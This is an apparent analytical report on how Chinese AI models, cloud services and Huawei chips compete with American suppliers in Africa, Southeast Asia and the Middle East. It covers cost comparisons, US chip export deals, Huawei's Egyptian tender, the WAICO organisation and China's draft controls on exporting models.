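cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of one check) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The example below uses the June prices for Kimi and Claude and ignores the cost of input. The other numbers are invented.

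| | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $3.40 | $25.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| Attempts that succeed | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per finished task, without checking | $0.11 | $0.22 |
| Cost per finished task, with a $0.25 check each time | $0.53 | $0.50 |

The American model costs seven times as much per token as the Chinese one but only twice as much per finished task. It becomes slightly cheaper when the cost of having a person check the work is included. With these numbers, the two models cost the same when a check costs about 20 cents, which pays for four minutes of work at $3 an hour but only 24 seconds at $30 an hour. A cheap model that needs more supervision can therefore save money in Kampala even if it would not in San Francisco, where wages are higher.

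In 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, measured something close to cost per task. It found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, then DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, according to NIST. The American model was probably GPT-5-mini, the cheapest closed model in the comparison.

The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was not disinterested. The finding is still plausible, because American companies also sell small, cheap models. But it covers only one American model and a DeepSeek model from 2025, and the benchmarks included software engineering and cyber tasks, which have little to do with translating Acholi. It shows that Chinese models are not always cheaper, but not that American ones usually are.

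Language also affects the cost of using a model. Most models split other languages into more tokens than English, so the same sentence can cost several times more in Thai than in English at the same price per token. Akera and colleagues report that SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, can encode text in non-Latin scripts with as little as a ninth of the tokens that English-centred models need. Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan consultancy Qhala, estimates that training a model in African languages costs 3 to 30 times as much as in English, because so little text in those languages is in digital form.

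A downloaded model also costs money to run. Renting one chip at an assumed $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month, whether or not it is being used. The same money buys about 86 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, more than many small firms would use. Running a model in-house saves money only if the firm uses it heavily, though a firm may still want to do so for privacy.

JibuDocs probably has enough work, but its founder's comparison seems to overstate the savings from the Chinese model. A million dollars for a million files is a dollar per file, enough to buy 40,000 tokens of output, or about 30,000 words, at Claude's June price. Extracting the important facts from a legal file should take far less, though the estimate may include years of searches by users. A small American model would also have cost much less than Claude's flagship. Moses Kemibaro, who runs a digital marketing agency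 in Nairobi, gives a more modest figure of up to 90 percent savings after counting computing infrastructure. He compares using a more expensive model than a task needs to driving children to school in a sports car.

### Free computing and Kenya's data centre

Huawei offers African developers a year of free computing in its data centres and invites some to internships at its headquarters, according to *Китайський ШІ стрімко завойовує Африку*, a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times article. For a start-up that can't afford chips, the free computing may matter more than the price of a model. A former Amazon cloud adviser quoted in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026) complains that some American AI companies put applicants to their developer programmes through long reviews, while Chinese companies make help easier to get.

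Familiarity with Chinese models also matters. Young African engineers who study in China come home knowing how to use them, 彼得斯 notes in *美媒:中国AI技术帮助非洲书写未来*. Many Chinese phones sold in Africa come with Chinese AI tools preinstalled. Lexi Novitske of the investment firm Norrsken22 also links the turn to Chinese AI with American private investors pulling back from the continent, according to McLeod (2026) in *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI*.

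In Kenya, older infrastructure can help Chinese suppliers. At Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, Huawei built a data centre, financed by Chinese loans, that now provides computing services to the Kenyan government. M-Pesa, the country's main mobile payment system, also runs on Huawei technology. 张 reports plans to use DeepSeek's technology against telecoms fraud in some Kenyan projects. Kenyan officials already know these suppliers and have contracts with them, so adding a Chinese AI service is easier than it would be in a country without those ties.

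That does not mean China planned Kenya's digital policy. Pollio (2026) observes in *Silicon Elsewhere* that Kenya has put digital technology at the centre of its national strategy for two decades. *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* cites research showing that domestic African politics shaped Chinese aid and investment in several industries, including telecoms. Other African governments have chosen differently. Rwanda, for example, signed an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into its government and schools.

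### Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia

Developers in Southeast Asia face a similar language problem but have more money and better connections. Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, develops the SEA-LION models for 11 regional languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It built a 27-billion-parameter version on Google's Gemma 3 in 2025 and added one built on Qwen that November. A government that can pay its own engineers to adapt models can switch from one base model to another.

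Private developers in the region have been just as flexible in choosing a base model. Akera and colleagues describe Sailor, which a company lab and a university in Singapore built on Qwen for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao. They also describe SeaLLM, which Alibaba's own research institute built on an American model, Meta's Llama 2.

In Indonesia, the largest of the three markets, the telecoms company Indosat and GoTo, which runs ride-hailing and payment apps, launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024. It is the country's best-known national language model and handles Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Its first versions were built on American open models from Google and Meta. But GoTo also agreed that year to move its computing to Alibaba's cloud, making it a large customer of a Chinese provider. The lower prices of Chinese cloud providers in the region may partly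 explain GoTo's decision.

Of the three countries, Malaysia has moved furthest towards Chinese hardware and has come under the most American pressure. It announced a national system running DeepSeek on Huawei chips, though the announcement was short-lived, and later showed interest in Huawei for a larger project. The United States did not object in the same way to Singapore's use of Qwen, presumably because it can't block model downloads as it can chips.

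### Are developers choosing China?

Munga argues that the popularity of Chinese open models "should not be read as choosing China". In Munga's view, developers choose the products China offers and would choose differently if American companies offered competitive ones. Sunbird's use of Gemma is strong evidence for this, although Munga calls it a switch and Sunbird uses both. Curacel divides work between Chinese and Western models, and Singapore builds on whichever model suits it, which also fits Munga's argument. None of these developers seems to treat the choice as political.

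The argument is weaker for governments and infrastructure, because a start-up can replace Qwen in weeks but Kenya can't easily replace a data centre financed by a Chinese loan. Chinese policy also partly shapes what China offers, and the loans and training it provides can turn a series of practical choices into a lasting preference. Gitau expects Chinese AI to become the normal choice in Africa, as Chinese phones did. If American companies keep their best models closed and expensive, this may happen even though developers never meant to choose China.

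African officials and researchers mostly want to avoid depending on either China or the United States. John Tanui, the senior civil servant in Kenya's digital ministry, says African countries want to use the strengths of both. When Anthropic restricted one of its models on the US government's instructions in 2026, Kenyan officials took it as a warning that they could lose access to American services without notice. Malaysia's investment ministry similarly insisted on the country's right to set its own policy.

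African business leaders have also warned against relying too heavily on Chinese AI, according to the China Media Project. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers want governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models rather than simply import finished technology. Sunflower is roughly the kind of system they want. Sunbird can keep the Ugandan text it collected and train another model on it if Qwen or Gemma becomes unavailable, but it will still depend on others for chips.

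## Who is supplying AI to the Middle East?

The largest AI data centres planned in the Middle East will run on American chips, while Chinese companies sell the same governments cloud services, camera systems and software for managing cities. In the Gulf, the US government has used its control over chip exports to loosen some of these ties with China. It focused much less on Egypt until August 2026, when it learned that Huawei had offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

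### How chips became a bargaining tool

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and extended the rules to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries a year later, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Officials feared that Chinese companies would get the chips through intermediaries in those countries. The rules also gave Washington bargaining power, because the Commerce Department can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it.

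The first big deal involved G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi's government. Under the Biden administration, G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft that included data centres in the UAE. In February 2024 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 had also sold its investments in Chinese companies, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate from China completely.

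In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought Nvidia's best chips almost freely. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, could each have bought up to roughly 50,000 top chips over three years and applied for more. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got none. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, objects that the rule left long-standing American partners in the Middle East out of the top tier.

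The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and began negotiating with countries one at a time. During Trump's tour of the Gulf that month, the administration announced deals to send the UAE and Saudi Arabia tens of thousands of advanced chips, and probably more than a million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was to get 18,000 Nvidia chips. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* reports that the UAE would be allowed up to a million chips, about 20 times the limit under the abandoned rule, and that a 5-gigawatt campus is planned in Abu Dhabi.

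The deals divided the administration and drew criticism from both parties in Congress. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that opponents feared Chinese companies would acquire the chips through countries with close ties to China, while supporters replied that refusing to sell would push those countries towards Chinese chips. For the Gulf, the supporters' argument was weak in 2025, because Huawei was offering the region only a few thousand older chips and could not have replaced a million from Nvidia. It is stronger for a small buyer like Egypt, whose needs Huawei might be able to meet.

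Shipments still needed licences after the May announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement is too brief for outsiders to judge how strictly those requirements keep Chinese companies away from the chips. The quantity was a small fraction of what the two sides had discussed in May, so Washington kept most of its leverage.

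It may since have given some of that up. Adeli, who writes a newsletter on American policy in the Middle East, reports that in July 2026 the department moved the UAE into Group A:5, the export category for core US allies, and that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need individual licences for Nvidia and AMD chips. If so, the UAE has negotiated much the same access that the Diffusion Rule would have reserved for 18 other countries. Washington could still move the UAE back, but it can no longer set new terms each time G42 wants more chips.

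### What the Gulf still buys from China

Chinese companies still supply AI and cloud services in the Gulf despite G42's break with Huawei. Huawei works with the telecoms operators STC in Saudi Arabia, Ooredoo in Qatar and Du in the UAE on cloud, 5G and AI services, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026). Huawei plans to invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud region by 2028. Alibaba opened a new data centre in Dubai in 2025 and has agreements to store cloud data in Oman. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, announced plans to put its research headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the UAE, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

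Chinese companies have kept winning business since the chip negotiations began. At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, ByteDance's cloud business announced that it would work with the Saudi operator Mobily to build its first physical infrastructure in the Middle East. Tencent obtained a licence to serve Saudi clients in government and finance. Semafor, which reported both deals, notes that Washington had offered chips to the Gulf partly on terms meant to keep Chinese technology companies out. So far, those terms seem to bind the companies that receive the chips more than the countries they operate in. In the UAE, for example, G42 gave up Huawei but Du did not.

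Saudi Arabia is also using a Chinese developer, MiniMax, for an Arabic AI model, according to a September 2026 headline in Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). The pattern is the same in the cloud market, where American chips often run Chinese models.

Defense One (2025) argues that some Chinese contracts matter more than their dollar value. Its main example is NEOM, a planned Saudi city. SenseTime has a $207 million joint venture there with a company owned by the sovereign wealth fund, and another deal, worth $100 million, brings in self-driving technology from China's Pony.ai. Later suppliers would have to make their products work with this software, and a Saudi endorsement could help Chinese companies sell in Africa and South Asia. That influence depends on NEOM being finished and admired, and neither is certain.

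China's deals are small in value. Middle East Broadcasting Networks (MBN), the US-funded publisher of the news site Alhurra, keeps a database of Chinese activity in the region. It lists dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. The largest with a published value is a $206 million SenseTime joint venture announced in 2022. Lee writes that much of the activity involves surveillance and smart cities, and little of it involves the computing power needed for frontier AI. SenseTime, for example, worked on AI systems for Riyadh Season, an entertainment festival.

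MBN's funding gives it a reason to favour this conclusion, but figures from other sources are consistent with it. Tencent has invested $150 million in Saudi Arabia so far. In December 2025 Qatar launched an AI company, Qai, that plans to invest $20 billion in infrastructure with the investment firm Brookfield, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025). The secret terms of many Chinese deals are a larger source of uncertainty. Price is also a poor measure of a surveillance contract's importance, since face recognition software costs far less than a data centre but can become part of daily police work.

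China does better when the comparison includes ordinary digital infrastructure. *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert*, by MBN data editor Wang, found no clear winner between the two countries. Wang credits China with building quickly and avoiding political and cultural entanglements, and concludes that Gulf leaders can choose what they want from each country.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt has less money to spend than the Gulf states, and American AI companies had not traditionally seen it as a target market. But it has more than 100 million people and many engineers, and undersea cables linking Europe, Asia and Africa pass through its territory.

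Huawei had been working in Egypt for decades. In 2024 it opened a cloud region in Cairo, and it has said it will invest $300 million in the country over five years, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. That September, China and Egypt announced five technology agreements on subjects including worker training, chip design research and an open-source Arabic language model.

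In 2026 the Egyptian government invited bids for AI computing equipment and services. Bloomberg obtained Huawei's proposal and reported on it on 26 August. Huawei offered 1,408 of its top-end Ascend 950 chips for a training cloud, where the government could build or adapt its own models. Another 600 chips, either Ascend 950s or the older 910B, would go into two inference clusters, which run trained models. Huawei planned to finish the infrastructure in 12 months.

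The system would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of the public sector. Accounts of the bid give much more detail about surveillance than about military use. The software, from Huawei and its partner iFlytek, would recognise people and vehicles and combine information from across a city on one screen. One slide showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among examples of basic video applications. Adeli adds that the infrastructure would support Egypt's civil registry.

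Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, told Alhurra that the same computers could also support medium-sized applications in health care, education, farming and public utilities. He said Nvidia's chips were more powerful and had better-established software, but Huawei's were cheaper and might be easier to get under American restrictions.

Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, pointed out that control of the centre would depend on who holds the encryption keys and manages the software and its updates, as well as on its location in Egypt. Such control matters most for military systems and population records. Azzam added that switching suppliers later could be expensive, though this would also be true if the first supplier were Western. Huawei's bid carried the added risk that new American restrictions would interrupt deliveries or software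 updates after the centre opened.

### Washington's counter-offer and Xi's visit

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a group to make a rival offer. A spokesperson said Egypt was one of dozens of countries talking to Washington about American AI. The administration already had a programme to promote American AI exports, but had focused its AI diplomacy in the Middle East on Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

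theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, called Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers. That overstates how far the American effort had got, since at the time it consisted of approaches to the three companies. It was still unclear at the end of August whether anyone had submitted a formal American bid. Nor was it clear whether Washington would object to the surveillance and military uses or simply offer to supply the chips for them. It has the power to set limits, because AI chips for Egypt need an American licence.

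China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit to Egypt since 2016. That day Business Today Egypt reported that the communications ministry had signed a letter of intent with the American company Cisco to expand the government's use of AI (*Egypt’s ICT Ministry partners with Cisco to advance national AI strategy*, 2026). Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology but signed no concrete agreements on either, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula (*Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech*, 2026). The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an unnamed "US consortium of data centre developers".

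### Did Nvidia win the tender?

On 8 September, Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies signed agreements to build a data centre in Egypt with Nvidia technology. The ministry expects it to start with 20 megawatts over three years and grow to 200 megawatts, attracting $200 million of foreign investment at first and $1 billion by completion, according to Developing Telecoms. The project was almost certainly separate from the tender, although it looked like the result because it was announced so soon after Xi's visit.

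| | Government tender | Nvidia-based data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who would own or run it | Egyptian government | Vodafone Business, Elsewedy and Cassava |
| Intended users | Military, surveillance and other public bodies | Companies and public bodies that rent capacity |
| Chips | 2,008 Huawei Ascend chips in the only known bid | Nvidia chips, number undisclosed |
| Cost | Undisclosed | $200 million at first, $1 billion planned |
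| Status in late 2026 | No reported award | Agreements signed, no reported construction milestones |

The projects have different backers. None of the three companies building the data centre is American or belonged to the group that the State Department was trying to assemble. Vodafone Business is part of a British telecoms group, Elsewedy is an Egyptian engineering company, and Cassava operates data centres across Africa. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory* describes a commercial service that will rent out computing power, and does not mention the tender. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* reports that the communications minister likewise presented the project as a sign of private-sector confidence.

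Cassava's interest in Egypt also predates Huawei's bid. A company announcement reposted by Business Quest set out plans to put Nvidia chips in South African data centres by June 2025 and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Competition with Huawei may have affected when the partners signed, but it did not prompt the plan to expand to Egypt.

Still, the new centre could weaken the case for Huawei's bid. Cassava expects government bodies to be among its customers, so a ministry that needs computing power could rent it there instead of waiting for the tender, though the military and police may be less willing to put their systems in a commercial centre.

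The Nvidia project would probably be much more powerful than Huawei's, even in its first phase. Twenty megawatts could run about 10,000 top Nvidia chips, assuming 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. But at an assumed $40,000 each, those chips would cost $400 million, twice the initial investment. Cassava's plans also suggest a smaller number. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* reports 12,000 chips for Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco together, over three to four years. Even a quarter of those would probably give Egypt several times the computing power in Huawei's bid.

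All this depends on Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy building their planned AI data centre in Egypt. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals* describes the joint venture as "potential". Williams (2026) writes in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* that there were no public reports of construction milestones or customer contracts by 7 November. Williams considers electricity the main risk, because Egypt has had energy shortages for years. Cassava was also late in South Africa, where it began installing chips in March 2026, nine months after its original deadline.

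Egypt has meanwhile continued to court American suppliers. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* that Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia in September on AI, computing and digital skills. In October the ministry announced plans for five to seven "mega data centres" within four to five years, and it expects some of them to serve foreign customers by 2030 (Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*). XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) reports that in November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed developer, Magnom Properties, announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital.

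Egypt had not chosen a supplier for the original tender by the end of August, and no award had become public by early December, so Huawei could still win it.

### Why Huawei has struggled to export chips

Egypt is the latest of several governments that Huawei has tried to supply with Ascend chips.

| Buyer | What Huawei would supply | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, 2025 | Low thousands of Ascend 910B chips | No completed sale |
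| Malaysia, 2025 | 3,000 Ascend servers by 2026 | Malaysia retracted the announcement |
| Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 chips, at least 1,408 of them Ascend 950s | No reported award |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Chips for a $494 million national project | Under consideration in August |

In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Thailand a small number of its older 910B chips, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had little reason to accept, because they were negotiating for far larger numbers of better American chips.

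Malaysia's plan was more ambitious. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the government intended to install 3,000 Ascend servers nationwide, which would have made Malaysia the first country to adopt the technology on that scale. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, the plan would have required 24,000 chips. Huawei was offering other countries far fewer, so limited supply might have stopped the plan even without American pressure.

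The United States also tries to deter buyers directly. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using some of Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export controls, even outside the United States. It reasoned that Huawei had probably made the chips using American technology, without the required licence. The warning gives a bank or telecoms company that does business in America a strong reason to avoid the chips. A government's security services may care less, and it is unclear whether American officials raised the warning with Cairo.

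Huawei showed signs of better chip supply by 2026. It offered Egypt the 950DT, a higher-ranked chip than the 910C, which it could not spare a year earlier. The Next Web reports that the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business has said the company is also studying whether to sell the chips there. But an offer of 2,008 chips is weak evidence that Huawei could fill a large foreign order, and it would also have to maintain the chips for years while meeting demand at home. Meanwhile, it can serve some foreign customers through the cloud rental it began in November.

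Even an unsuccessful Huawei bid can help the buyer. The State Department started organising an American offer for Egypt only after it learned of Huawei's, and the ministry was negotiating with Nvidia within a month. Other governments that Washington has neglected may conclude that inviting a Chinese bid is a good way to get American attention, though this works only while Washington believes Huawei can deliver.

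## What does the Chinese government want from AI exports?

The Chinese government says it wants to help developing countries catch up in AI, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation to do so. It also wants foreign users for Chinese companies and a larger say in technical standards. Chinese labs appear to have published their models for commercial reasons, and Beijing backed the practice once it was working. This explanation fits the public evidence better than the claim by two US House committees that free Chinese models are a deliberate scheme to make other countries dependent and charge them later. Since October, however, the government has been drafting rules that would give it a say in which models leave the country.

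### Aims in official documents

China has issued several international plans for AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a 2024 plan for "capacity building" (helping other countries gain the skills and equipment to use AI), and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The 2025 plan is the broadest, but it contains no budget. In it, the government supports open-source AI, offers developing countries help with data centres and networks, and calls for common technical standards and for rules to be negotiated mainly at the United Nations.

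The most specific offer since then is fairly small. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries.

China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which members adopted by consensus in July 2024 with American support. Such resolutions are not binding, but the General Assembly suits China because each country has one vote and most members are developing countries. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's diplomacy may be "more performative than substantive", but argue that it earns goodwill while the United States remains wary of international bodies.

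They also see a commercial benefit. If other countries adopt rules modelled on China's, Chinese exporters will already comply with them and American companies will have to adapt. Some of China's rules are political. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial disputes.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

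China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. Some, such as Brazil and Indonesia, can buy AI from both China and the United States. American export controls largely prevent others, such as Russia and Iran, from buying American AI.

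WAICO has modest powers. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. None of these would let WAICO inspect an AI company or punish a member that ignored its standards.

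The organisation has also done little so far. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first founding member to approve it. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) said the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

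People disagree about how WAICO relates to the United Nations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) presents it as a counterweight to American influence over global AI norms. WAICO could be all of these, since China can support UN talks and still want a smaller body headquartered in Shanghai.

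In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade ago to finance development. They argue that WAICO mainly offers access to models instead of loans. The comparison overstates WAICO's importance, because governments had to deal with the bank to get its money, while anyone can download Qwen without joining WAICO.

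### Why do Chinese companies give models away?

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in November 2026 that publishing model weights is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and that "the monetization phase has begun". As evidence, they cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy have also written about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese labs are making heavy losses while receiving support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

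Chinese companies describe their motives differently. Zhipu, or Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, told an interviewer that the leadership changed its mind because DeepSeek's R1 showed that a lab could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API".

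The shortage of chips gives the labs another reason to publish their models, since foreign hosts can run them on their own hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as America. Cheung and Wang put AI spending by America's four biggest technology companies in 2025 at $350 billion or more, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals.

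Losing money now and charging later doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Li described Zhipu's approach this way: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." That is an ordinary plan for a start-up. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | If the state planned dependence | If companies wanted users | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Money depends on open release or foreign adoption | Labs with closed models get similar support | Leading labs receive state support, but support alone fits both |
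| Choice of open or closed | Labs publish even when selling access would pay better | Labs close models they can sell | ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed; Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but sells its Qwen 3 Max only through an API |
| Licences | Terms tie users to Chinese clouds or chips, or favour friendly governments | Terms target businesses that resell the model | Kimi K3's licence targets large hosts; Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has almost no conditions |
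| Statements | Officials tell labs to publish | Managers talk about fame, trust and revenue | Managers at Zhipu do; the State Council encourages openness in general terms |

ByteDance and Alibaba keep important models closed, which is the best evidence against a central plan. If Beijing were relying on open weights to make foreigners dependent, it would presumably not let two of its largest technology companies do this. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers wanted more API revenue, which sounds like a business dispute rather than a company carrying out state instructions.

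The timing also suggests this. Beijing had encouraged open-source software in general since 2021, but the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which promised to help developing countries build AI capabilities, seven months after R1's success.

Still, the government has its own reasons to like open models. Cheung and Wang note that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to published weights, and that Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run the models offline on secret data. Some Chinese scholars also hope the models will give China influence over rules abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries using free Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". The House committees fear something similar, although Zhang is an academic and not an official.

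The House committees are probably right that Beijing wants other countries to rely on Chinese technology, but they have not shown that this is why the labs publish their models. The reason matters because a lab that wants users will stop publishing when it can earn more from a closed model, whatever the government prefers, whereas a government that wants other countries to be dependent would pay labs to keep publishing.

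### What Kimi K3's licence changes

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a Chinese lab trying to earn more from an open model. Hosts with more than $20 million in annual sales need a separate agreement, whereas the licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, required large commercial users only to display the model's name.

A ministry or start-up that runs K3 for itself doesn't need such an agreement, but few can run it because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, two more than Sunbird needed to train Sunflower. At $4 per chip per hour, ten chips would cost about $29,000 a month. Most users will therefore reach K3 through a host, and Moonshot can charge large hosts, which may pass the cost on to their users.

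This supports the House committees' claim that Chinese labs have begun to charge, but it is not evidence that the state is behind the charges. Meta, an American company, put a similar condition in its Llama licences for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's threshold is far lower, probably because it needs revenue from hosts, while Meta mainly wanted to stop its largest rivals from using Llama.

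Competition also limits what Moonshot can demand. If it charges hosts too much, they can switch to a model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and advertised "borderless access", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, but the controls gave it an obvious selling point.

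### Beijing's plans to limit model exports

As Chinese models improve, publishing them conflicts more with the government's wish for control. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

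Ten days later Xi urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The ministry was still in talks with AI and chip companies that week, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

Chinese experts had already proposed a compromise. At a Supreme Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models only file paperwork, that frontier models undergo a security review and face export controls, and that the most sensitive models generally stay closed. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them at a dangerous scale. But anyone can rent those computers, which weakens this argument.

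On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies, including AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, would go on a restricted list. The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reaches the foreign user, according to the ministry's explanation in Xinhua:

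| Route to the foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not controlled |
| Small version running on the user's device | Not controlled |
| Weights already public | Not controlled |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Other installations on servers abroad | Export licence required |

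An automatic licence should let a company export almost as soon as it reports. The government would still learn about each release beforehand, and it could later tighten the procedure.

These rules would least restrict services that leave the Chinese company in control. Suppose a Kenyan ministry wanted to run a restricted, unpublished model on its own servers. The supplier would need a licence to provide it. It could offer the same model through an API without a licence, but the ministry would then have to send government data to the supplier, which fits poorly with China's promise to respect the buyer's sovereignty. A published model would avoid this problem, as long as Beijing kept approving publication.

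WAICO members might get better treatment. The ministry promised "more facilitation and support" for exports that members need for training, shared technology and joint rules. It has not said what this support would include, but easier access to restricted models would give countries a practical reason to join.

Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the controls are not final. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download that month. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries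 do not appear to have published a final version of the controls by early December.

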